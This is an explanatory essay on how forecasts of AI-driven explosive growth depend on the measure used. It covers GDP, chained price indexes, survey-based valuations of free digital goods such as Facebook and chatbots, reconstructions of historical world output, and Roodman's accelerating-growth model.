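# GDP, AI-inclusive GDP and physical metrics in forecasts of explosive growth

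## What is explosive growth, and growth in what?

In economics and in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), "explosive growth" means economic growth about ten times faster than today's. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers think machines able to do nearly all human work could raise that to 30% or more, but many other economists doubt it. Most of the debate is about gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of how much an economy produces. Some forecasts are instead about the output of the AI sector alone, or about physical quantities such as energy, robots and computing power, and these can grow at very different rates from GDP.

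In one year of a heavily automated future, the number of robots could double, along with the energy consumed by robots, factories and data centres. An economist who accounted for the AI sector separately, as if it were a country trading with everyone else, could find that its output had tripled. Statistical offices could meanwhile report that real GDP had grown by 4%, a good but unexceptional rate by present standards. A few definitions are enough to explain how all these figures could be correct at once.

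### What GDP counts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the American national accounts. Its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces within its borders. Final goods are those that households or governments consume, firms invest in, or foreigners buy as exports. Intermediate goods are those that firms use up in making something else.

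Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread to a family for $5. GDP goes up by $5, the price of the bread. Adding up every sale would give $8. The BEA also publishes that kind of total, called gross output, but it counts the wheat three times. The $5 is also the sum of each business's value added, which is its sales minus the cost of the inputs it bought: $1 for the farmer, $1 for the miller and $3 for the baker.

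The same rules determine how AI enters GDP. A new data centre is an investment, so it is a final good and enters GDP. The electricity it uses is an intermediate good. If a family pays for a chatbot, that is consumption, and GDP includes it directly. If a law firm pays for the same chatbot, the payment is a business cost, and the chatbot's work appears in GDP only as part of the value of the legal services the firm sells.

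Nominal GDP is GDP measured at the prices of the day. If the baker sells the same number of loaves next year at $5.50, nominal GDP has grown by 10% and nobody has any more bread. Callen (2008) explains in *What Is Gross Domestic Product?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, that comparing two years therefore requires an adjustment for price changes. The adjusted figure is real GDP. If the price of a robot halves and buyers spend the same total on robots as the year before, the real quantity doubles. Economists call the price index that turns spending into a quantity a deflator. For products that improve quickly, measured real growth depends heavily on whether the deflator treats a better product as a cheaper one.

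Gross world product (GWP) is the total GDP of all countries. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) offers two ways to think about it. GWP is the world's population multiplied by average income, and it is also everything the world economy produces in a year, with each thing weighted by its value. GWP doubles if either population or average income doubles while the other stays the same. In terms of production, the doubling can come from more phones and laptops or from better ones.

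### Growth rates and doubling times

Because growth compounds, its long-run effect is hard to see from an annual percentage. A quantity that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives roughly the same answer: at 2% a year, a quantity doubles in about 35 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
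|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3.2% | 22 years | 1.4 |
| 4% | 18 years | 1.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The 3.2% row roughly matches the world economy's current growth. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected world economic growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the following two years. The bottom row shows the growth of robots and energy in the imagined year. At that rate, both would grow a thousandfold in ten years, while GDP growing at 4% would rise by half.

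### The 30% threshold

The most used definition of explosive growth comes from Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who set the threshold at 30% annual growth in gross world product (GWP). At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Davidson describes this as fitting ten years' worth of improvement in housing, medical care, computers and other things into one year, though the figure is closer to nine if normal growth is 3% a year. Electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven at ten times the speed. Some fields could continue at their present pace if others sped up enough to bring total growth to 30%. Davidson adds that such growth would not necessarily be good.

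Davidson had a practical reason for choosing GWP, because his colleague Ajeya Cotra was forecasting the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year. Davidson wanted to check whether economics gave strong grounds to expect 3% growth until 2100, which would also rule out transformative AI in this sense before then.

Other writers have changed the definition but kept GDP as the measure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require real GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 60 and it then rebounded to 81, it would grow 35% in the second year but remain below its earlier peak. Erdil and Besiroglu also define output as the figures that statistical agencies produce, under conditions at least as good as those in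 today's leading economies. *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu, sets the threshold at no less than ten times the past century's annual growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy applies this to income per head, which grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century. Ten years of growth at 20% would equal about 90 years at that rate, and the world went from covered wagons to rockets in about 90 years.

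### How AI could bring it about

The basic case for explosive growth depends on which inputs to production are "accumulable". Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), uses this term for an input that increases when output increases. Machines and buildings are accumulable because a society can spend part of its output on making more of them. Workers once were too, when more food meant more surviving children, but since about 1880 people in the richer countries have had fewer children as they grew wealthier. Davidson uses laptops to illustrate the resulting limit. If the workers who can make the best use of them receive a billion excellent laptops, output rises. A second billion helps less, and after ten billion the next billion adds almost nothing because nobody is left to use them. If AI systems could do whatever a person can do with a laptop, output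 could be spent on more labour as well as more machines, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit how much the extra machines produce.

Output can then feed its own growth. In the simplest model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the theory, the stock of machines changes each year by sAK − dK, where K is the number of machines, A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into building more of them, and d is the share that wears out. With illustrative values of A = 1, s = 40% and d = 10%, a hundred machines build 40 more in a year and ten wear out, leaving 130. That is 30% growth without any new inventions. If AI also takes over research and A starts to rise, growth gets faster every year. Research has this effect because a design, unlike a machine, can serve any number of factories at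 once. Doubling the factories and their workforce doubles output even with the old designs, and better designs raise it further, so doubling every input more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

### Growth in what?

In that model, machines, output and GDP all grow together because there is only one good, which serves as both machinery and consumption, and the modeller calls the total GDP. Real economies make millions of different things, whose quantities and prices change at different rates, so measured growth depends on what one counts. The economist Anton Korinek raised this point when he reviewed a draft of Davidson's report. Korinek recalls in *Comments on GWP Growth* that his first reaction was to ask "growth in what?" He pointed out that national accountants built GDP around people. Final goods are the things that humans consume, or the equipment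 that will make such things later. Most of what an AI system itself uses, such as energy and server maintenance, counts as intermediate goods.

The measures that forecasters use fall into three families:

- **Real GDP**, with its world total GWP, is meant to track the final goods and services that an economy produces for people, weighted by what buyers pay for them.
- **AI-inclusive GDP** is meant to track the AI economy's own production, or its own use of resources, including what standard GDP does not count separately.
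- **Physical metrics** are meant to track how much an economy makes and runs, in units such as kilowatt-hours, tonnes of steel, robots or computer chips.

Forecasts and estimates in these families can look very different. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) proposes an "AI GDP", the value added of an AI sector that trades with the human economy, and estimates that it grew about 27-fold in the United States in 2024 after adjustment for quality and prices. The paper presents this measure as a complement to ordinary GDP and says that both perspectives "capture real features of the same underlying economy". *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Binder does not convert this into a GDP figure, arguing that such a boom would upend the prices that any conversion needs.

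We can reconstruct the imagined year's 4% growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. If a good takes 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to the total. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) sets out this rule for consumption, and here we apply it to everything in GDP. If robots get cheaper about as fast as they multiply, they still take only 1% of spending, so doubling them adds one percentage point to GDP growth. If the other 99% of spending goes to things that grow by 3%, those add just under three points, and the total is about 4%. The extra energy goes mostly to factories and data centres, so GDP reflects it only through the final goods it helps to make. Much the same is true of the AI sector's tripled output if its customers are mostly other firms.

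If robots had accounted for 30% of spending, the same doubling would have pushed GDP growth past Davidson's 30% threshold. Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves, either GDP or prosperity could grow explosively without the other doing so.

The sentence "explosive growth is unlikely" is incomplete without a measure of growth. It could mean that GWP will never rise by 30% in a year, which is the measure used in Davidson's definition. It could also mean that factories and power stations cannot multiply that fast, or that the AI sector's own expansion will stall. Someone might well believe the claim about GWP and reject the other two.

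## How does real GDP turn many goods into one growth rate?

Robots that double in number while taking 1% of spending add one percentage point to GDP growth. National accountants do a version of this sum for every good. Write σ for a good's share of total spending and g for the growth of its quantity. Then

real growth = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + σ₃g₃ + …

where the shares add up to one. Trammell explains why spending shares make sense as weights. People buy a good until a little more of it is worth only what it costs them, so its price shows how much they value the next unit. Housing takes a large part of most budgets, so 1% more of it is worth a lot to people, whereas 1% more salt is worth almost nothing, however many tonnes that comes to.

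The formula is exact only for very small changes. Over a whole year, prices change and the shares change with them, so someone has to decide which year's prices to use.

### Old prices, new prices and chained prices

The choice of which year's prices to use can greatly change measured growth. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) imagines an economy that makes only apples and brass. In the first year, people consume three units of each, at $1 a unit. Then a new process cuts the price of brass to $0.10, and people consume 15 units of it, while the price and consumption of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50.

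Economists call the first calculation a Laspeyres index and the second a Paasche index. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two years:

- Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀
- Paasche = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀
- Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index usually overstates growth because it values even the fifteenth unit of brass at $1, though people bought that much only because brass had become cheap. The Paasche index usually understates growth because it values even the first three units at $0.10. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, and here it shows output growing by a factor of 2.02.

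Real GDP over many years can be calculated with a fixed-base or a chained index. A fixed-base index values every year's output at one year's prices. A chained index compares each year's output only with the previous year's, using prices from those two years, and multiplies the annual changes together.

The United States used fixed prices until the mid-1990s, so changing the base year changed the growth rates recorded for past years. Falling computer prices exposed this problem. According to *Alternative Measures of Real GNP*, they fell by about 15% a year from 1982 to 1988, and growth in gross national product, a close relative of GDP, was about 0.3 percentage points a year lower with 1987 prices than with 1982 prices. Shortly before switching to a chained measure, BEA pointed to a quarter in which the economy grew by the fixed-price measure but shrank by the chained one.

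In 1996, as Whelan describes, the US Department of Commerce adopted Irving Fisher's chained index for all its "real" totals. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, credit it with removing a major source of bias. BEA (1996) put average growth for 1959–94 at 3.2% a year, 0.2 percentage points higher than before, and growth for 1987–94 at 2.3%, 0.1 points lower. The revision included other changes, such as a new treatment of government investment, but chaining would push the estimates in these directions, because fixed 1987 prices give computers too little weight in earlier years, when they were more expensive, and too much in later years, when they were cheaper.

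### A worked example

Suppose an economy has two goods, A and B, and each takes half of spending. The quantity of A grows by 50% a year and that of B by 2%. After ten years, A has risen by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, and B by a factor of 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. A fixed-base index keeps the original equal weights, so it shows output rising by a factor of (57.7 + 1.22) ÷ 2, or about 29.

To chain the index, we need to know how prices respond, which depends on how readily buyers swap one good for the other. We assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so if A becomes 1% cheaper relative to B, people buy only about 0.5% more of it relative to B. To sell 1% more A relative to B, sellers must therefore cut its relative price by about 2%. If both quantities start at one, A's relative price is 1 ÷ (A/B)². Spending on A relative to B is relative price times relative quantity, or 1 ÷ (A/B),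 so it falls as A becomes more abundant relative to B.

After one year, A/B is 1.5 ÷ 1.02, or 1.47. A's relative price has fallen to 0.46, and people spend 68 cents on A for every dollar on B, so A's share is 0.68 ÷ 1.68, or 40%. Putting that share into the formula gives a growth rate of 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 2%, or about 21%. Repeating the steps gives:

| Year | Quantity of A | Quantity of B | A's price relative to B | A's share of spending | Growth rate at these shares | Ideal chained index |
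|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 26% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 40% | 21% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 32% | 17% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 13% | 8% | 1.93 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 1.22 | 0.0004 | 2% | 3% | 2.39 |

The last column assumes that the accountants update the shares continuously and that people divide their budgets in the same way however rich they are. The index then equals 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B), which after ten years is 2 ÷ (0.017 + 0.820), or 2.39. A Fisher index chained once a year gives a similar 2.43. The same ten years of production amount to 29-fold growth at the first year's prices, 2.4-fold growth when chained, and 24% growth at the last year's prices.

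Even an unlimited supply of A would have raised the chained index only to 2.44, because 1/A can't fall below zero. By year ten, A has already added nearly all the growth it can, and the remaining growth is mostly B's 2%. This depends on the elasticity being below one. If it were above one, A's share would rise as A got cheaper, and growth would climb towards 50% a year. Economists who doubt that AI will bring explosive GDP growth often have an elasticity below one in mind.

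### Can a smooth curve hide an abrupt change?

US real GDP grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2021, which Wentworth found oddly low. In 1960, a laptop, a smartphone with maps of most of the world, noise-cancelling earbuds and an internet connection would each have cost more than a hundred times an average income, if anyone could have made them. Wentworth argues that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Transistors became perhaps a trillion times cheaper, so all the transistors of 1960 are worth almost nothing at recent prices.

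Some forecasters argue that AI progress will probably be smooth because real GDP has grown smoothly through electricity, cars and computers. Wentworth replied that we can learn "basically-nothing" about AI progress from that smooth curve. Even after a sudden leap in AI, some goods, such as paintings by old masters, would stay expensive and dominate the GDP figures.

The argument is strongest when GDP is calculated at fixed recent prices, which the United States doesn't do. Wentworth acknowledged this but expected the lesson to hold for chained figures over long periods. A commenter, Bethel, answered that nearly all OECD countries now use chaining. The two-good example suggests that Wentworth is partly right. If A starts with half of spending, growth in the first year is above 20%, so the boom is easy to see. If all ten years of growth had arrived in one year, an annually chained Fisher index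 would have jumped sixfold. But if A starts with only 1% of spending, growth in the first year is under 2.5%, and even an unlimited supply of A would add only about 1% to GDP in total. A smooth GDP curve is therefore decent evidence that there has been no sudden leap in goods that make up a large part of spending, but poor evidence about leaps in technologies that were still a small part of it, as computing was for decades.

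Another commenter, maximkazhenkov, thought the falling weight of electronics in GDP was appropriate, because a typical transistor helped plan a moon mission or run a bank in 1960 and now helps someone watch high-definition videos. Wentworth accepted that extra units are worth less, but thought current prices undervalue the earlier ones, because the first thousand iPhones could have sold for far more than the rest.

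The same commenter imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot in the process. If it is very cheap from the first day, it adds little to GDP and wipes out much of the healthcare industry, so GDP could fall. On this view, GDP is a fair guide to progress only when new technologies spread gradually.

### Why old prices are no cure

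An alternative is to use fixed prices from before the change. In an update to the essay, Wentworth wrote that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better as a measure of how well off people are, but would be roughly the right number for how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. GDP at today's prices could therefore show how strange we should expect the future to look. Wentworth also noted that this is hard to do in practice because nobody knows what a smartphone would have cost in 1960.

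Trammell raises a more basic objection by supposing that the oceans turned into orange juice. They hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres, so at $2 a litre the juice would be worth more than ten million times the world's annual GDP. A fixed-price index that counted it all as output would show the greatest economic explosion in history, even though people living near a beach would gain free orange juice and life would otherwise go on much as before.

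The 29-fold figure in the two-good example has the same fault on a smaller scale. It values the 58th unit of A as highly as the first, though buyers would pay less than a thousandth as much for the 58th. A chained index avoids this by revaluing A as it becomes more common. It also adds up what each increase was worth to buyers when it arrived, which is close to what one of Wentworth's readers proposed as the ideal. But Trammell notes that the total can depend on the order in which goods improve, unless people all have the same tastes and divide their budgets the same way at every income.

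### What better statistics could repair

Other gaps in GDP are unrelated to falling shares, and statisticians could fill them with enough data. Free products are the most obvious example. Brynjolfsson (2025), in conference slides on *GDP-B*, contrasts three cases. When people buy more cars, both GDP and the benefit to consumers rise. When they use free maps on their phones more, they benefit but GDP stays the same. When they stop buying the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and read Wikipedia instead, they benefit but GDP falls.

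GDP also excludes work that people do at home for themselves. It counts the ingredients of a home-cooked meal but not the cooking, which it would count in a restaurant. The United States publishes a separate account of unpaid housework, and Trammell mentions a proposed "expanded GDP" that would include home production.

Quality improvements are hard to measure even in things people pay for. Suppose someone buys a $200 camera and a $300 phone, then later replaces both with a single $300 phone that has an equally good camera. Spending has fallen by $200, but the buyer has lost nothing. To record this properly, statisticians would have to treat the second phone as cheaper than the first. They often do this by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature. But US statisticians began applying this method to smartphones only in January 2018, by which time phones had replaced most cameras. People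 took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of each fell from about 50 cents to nothing.

A new product is an extreme case of the same problem, because it has no price in the year before it appears. Statistical offices usually leave it out of the comparison until they have prices for two years, so they miss the gain from its arrival. In theory they should use its "reservation price" for the year before, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, but they can't observe that price in any market.

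### GDP-B

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill the gaps left by new and free goods by asking people how much they would need to be paid to go without them. The B stands for benefits. An earlier draft (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that offered 2,885 American Facebook users a random sum between $1 and $1,000 to give up the site for a month. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that one in 200 would get what they had chosen, and they checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year.

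The simpler of the two methods adds this compensation to nominal GDP and then adjusts for inflation as usual. Facebook had 202 million American users in 2017, so it adds $102 billion to that year's GDP of $19.39 trillion. It adds nothing to GDP for 2003, before Facebook existed. Real growth over the 14 years rises from 28.82% to 29.50%, an increase of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

The second method needs a reservation price for 2003. The researchers estimated it at $2,152 a year by extending a line through the survey answers, leaving out the $1 and $1,000 offers. At that price, Facebook contributes 0.11 points a year. Including the extreme offers raises the reservation price to $8,126 and the contribution to nearly 0.4 points. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* reports that Facebook contributed between $231 billion and $1,013 billion to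 welfare from 2003 to 2017, depending on the reservation price.

They also tested smartphone cameras on 213 students in the Netherlands, some of whom had to let the researchers tape over their cameras for a month. The median student wanted about €68 for this, although a camera costs only $20–35 to make. The draft's calculation adds 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth, but its abstract gives 0.63. The lower figure follows from the inputs the draft lists, though students are not very typical of the Dutch population.

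Some economists object that GDP already includes the advertising that pays for free services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that advertisers pay for the number of viewers, regardless of how much those viewers benefit, and that Wikipedia carries no advertising. I find it harder to dismiss the objection that the payment people demand for giving up Facebook may overstate how much it benefits them, because Brynjolfsson's slides cite research attributing 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control.

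Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, later applied this approach to AI chatbots. They asked Americans whether they would give up all such tools for a month for an amount between $1 and $500. The average compensation demanded rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying by the number of users gives an annual benefit of $172 billion, up from $116 billion. Consumers worldwide spent only about $14 billion on these tools in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the benefit at $183 billion in July 2026. Most of the increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

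These figures are less reliable than those for Facebook because the choice was hypothetical. They also depend heavily on a minority of keen users. The median user in March 2026 wanted only $11.48 a month to give up access, and at that value the total would be about $16 billion. The average is the right figure for adding up everyone's benefit, but 12% of respondents refused even $500, so nobody knows how high the true average is.

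Even if the estimated benefit of chatbots is accurate, it adds far too little for explosive growth. It rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, about 0.2% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Brynjolfsson's slides give a much larger, "very preliminary" total of $900 a month per person for 24 categories of digital goods, or around 18% of average income. If all of that had appeared over 30 years, it would have added slightly more than half a percentage point a year to growth. The true figure may be higher, because the total doesn't adjust for switching between categories. Someone who gave up only social media could read more news instead, but someone who lost both could not, so adding up the separate answers may understate the loss from giving up all 24.

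### Counting free content at cost

Statistical agencies are wary of survey values because they value everything else at market prices or at cost. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), a BEA working paper, follows that convention. It treats free content as barter, in which viewers watch advertisements or hand over data in exchange for content valued at its production cost. It counts free versions of chatbots as marketing for the paid ones. Only free content that households use adds to GDP, because content that firms use is an intermediate good.

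On this basis, free content adds 0.04 percentage points a year to US real growth between 1929 and 1995, 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022, and 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025. The recent increase depends heavily on the assumption that AI content became 41% cheaper each year relative to other goods. The researchers had no direct measure of AI's quality, so they based part of their price index on the growth of training datasets. They describe the results as preliminary.

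The choice of weights also affects measured growth. By 2025, free digital content made up only 3% of the economy when valued at cost, although Americans spent nearly a third of their time online. Nakamura and colleagues note that weighting online content by time would make measured productivity grow much faster, but the result would no longer be consistent with GDP.

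## Does the historical record of faster and faster growth depend on the measure?

Forecasts of explosive growth often start from a record of world output that goes back much further than official statistics. The Open Philanthropy researcher David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Humanity's first doublings probably took thousands of years. Growth that has sped up so much before might do so again. But economists reconstructed most of this record from very thin evidence, and for most of history their estimates do not quite measure GDP in the modern sense.

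### People times subsistence

What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates go back to the year 1, and Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* still draws on them. The economist Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998) goes back a million years.

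De Long multiplied world population by average income. The population figures came from the economist Michael Kremer, who estimated 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 900 million in 1800. For income since 1820, De Long used Maddison's estimates, at fixed 1990 prices. He estimated earlier income from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long assumed that the same relationship held in the distant past.

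Before the new-goods correction described below, the resulting income figures stay between about $330 and $530 a year from a million BC until 1600. Between 10,000 BC and 1800, population grew 225-fold while income per person only doubled, so the output series is close to population multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman's series starts with the same calculation. Its figure for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400, Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income.

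Small changes in estimates of early income are unreliable. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that De Long's method gives a rise in income from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated a slight fall. Roodman's own series fills gaps by assuming that income rises and falls with population, so it shows income dipping after the Black Death, when historians think that European survivors became better off. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, whom De Long (2016) quotes in *Must-read*, objects to Maddison-style figures more generally because they assume that cost-of-living differences between places stayed the same for centuries.

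### With and without new goods

Maddison's figures also don't account for new kinds of goods. De Long remarked that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his current income if he could spend it only on things people already made before 1800. He tried to correct for this, drawing on an argument by the economist William Nordhaus. In some growth models, real output is purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending went to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. If the old kinds take only a quarter of spending, the range of goods has grown about fourfold, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four. He effectively acknowledged that this adjustment was somewhat arbitrary, and also published an "ex-Nordhaus" series without it.

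The two series agree in 1990, so the correction lowers the income estimates for earlier years. It reduces estimated average income in 1800 from $722 to $195. The annual growth rates below are calculated from De Long's totals.

| Period | Growth per year without new goods | Growth per year with new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
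| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 1950–1975 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 1975–2000 | 3.3% | 4.1% |

Before 1800 the two series grow at the same rate. After 1800 the correction for new goods adds about 0.7 percentage points to each year's growth rate, so output grows 234-fold by 2000 instead of 59-fold. The correction also makes growth accelerate earlier. With new goods, the growth rate more than doubles at the start of the nineteenth century, and output reaches twice its 1800 level by about 1848. Without them, growth picks up gradually, and output doesn't reach that level until about 1877. In both series growth is fastest in the third quarter of the twentieth century and then slows.

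Forecasters have mostly preferred figures that don't correct for new goods. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses such a series and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. Roodman leaves out the correction because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. If the correction starts in 1800, the sudden change in the series at that date is partly a result of that assumption.

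### The price of light

Nordhaus's best-known evidence concerns a single service, lighting. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus 1996) measures the price of light itself. Nordhaus chose lighting because a unit of light is the same in every century, whatever produces it. An ordinary price index can track the price of candles and later the price of kerosene, but it misses much of the gain when people switch from one to the other.

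The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how the economist William Nordhaus used a light meter to measure the light from 9 kg of burning firewood, and then from sesame oil in a Roman lamp. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would yield 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By 1900, the pay for 60 hours' work bought ten days of light from a carbon-filament bulb. By the early 1990s, it bought 52 years of light from compact fluorescent bulbs, about 500,000 times as much as the wood fire.

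Nordhaus calculated that traditional price indexes had understated the growth of lighting output since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Over two centuries, that is an error of about 3.5 percentage points a year, but if lighting took 1% of spending throughout, correcting it would add less than 0.04 points to the economy's annual growth. Other goods would need similar errors to justify anything like De Long's fourfold correction, and many services, such as haircuts, have changed much less.

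The history of lighting gives some support to De Long's choice of 1800 as a starting point. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's estimates that lighting efficiency grew by 0.04% a year from Babylonian lamps to the candles of the early nineteenth century, then by 3.5% a year until 1992. A correction that starts in 1800 therefore misses some earlier progress in lighting, but very little.

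### Energy as a second series

Energy use provides a check that doesn't require prices, although the early figures are just as rough. In 1971 the geologist Earl Cook estimated that hunters used about 5,000 kilocalories per person a day, counting food and firewood. His estimate was 12,000 for early farmers and 26,000 for north-western Europeans around 1400, who had draught animals, hearths and mills. On these estimates, energy use rose about fivefold over a period in which De Long's income figures without new goods rise by less than half. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Cook followed the most advanced societies while De Long estimated the world average. But fodder for a plough ox is an intermediate good, so people could still use much more energy without having much more to eat.

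After 1800 the relationship reversed. Estimates by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil put world energy use, including firewood, at about 20 exajoules in 1800, a little over 40 in 1900 and roughly 400 in 2000. Set beside De Long's figures, they give:

| Measure | Total growth, 1800–2000 | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 7-fold | – |
| Energy use | about 20-fold | about 3-fold |
| Output without new goods | 59-fold | 8-fold |
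| Output with new goods | 234-fold | 34-fold |

Energy use grew by about 0.8% a year in the nineteenth century and 2.2% in the twentieth, so the acceleration is not just a product of how economists value goods. But the size of the acceleration differs more than tenfold between energy use and De Long's fullest measure of output.

### Roodman's model

Roodman asked what the long record would imply if one simple rule had governed it throughout. The core of the model is

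growth rate of output = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants estimated from the data. The full model adds depreciation and random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything that follows. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, for instance because more people and wealth produce more ideas.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data starting in 10,000 BC, is 0.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the following ones would take 13 years, nine years, six years and so on. Output would double infinitely many times before about 2060. Roodman's fitted model reaches infinity sooner, in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model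 of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043.

Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either surge or collapse. He does not expect infinite output, which physics rules out. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently joking, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

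The date at which Roodman's model predicts an explosion in growth depends heavily on the measure. The median year is 2175 when the model is fitted to population instead of output. The model does so badly on output per person that the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BC, though Roodman had warned that the model suits total output better. Switching to De Long's output estimates matters less, moving the median year from 2031 to 2022 when both series stop in 2000.

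The model also fits the past two centuries poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of simulated histories. Growth since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts. On a smooth curve with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged less than 4% a year from 2000 to 2019. I think this error is a stronger reason to doubt the 2047 date than the absurdity of infinite output, because it concerns the years with the best data.

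### Can the early data carry it?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel examined where the premodern numbers came from. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Different sources tend to agree, partly because their authors copied one another. De Long had likewise written that the closeness of population estimates "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

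A modest error in one population estimate could remove the early acceleration. Kremer's figures imply that population grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, then by 0.06% a year until 1500. If 255 million people were alive in the year 1 instead of 170 million, growth would have slowed slightly, from 0.04% to 0.03%. That 50% difference is well within the 75% margin of error that Roodman takes from a climate-modelling database for that date.

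Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this speed-up continued an older trend. Growth could have made a single transition from one rate to another. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but replied that this mostly removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that the much better data since 1500 still show the growth rate rising over centuries, which a single jump explains poorly.

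Roodman, replying to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, argued that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output, which means a B of 1, but any B above zero eventually produces an explosion. Roodman also reran the model with all early output figures raised or lowered by their margins of error, and the median predicted year of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. This test moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the possibility that neighbouring figures are wrong in opposite directions, which would make the acceleration disappear. Roodman himself called the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

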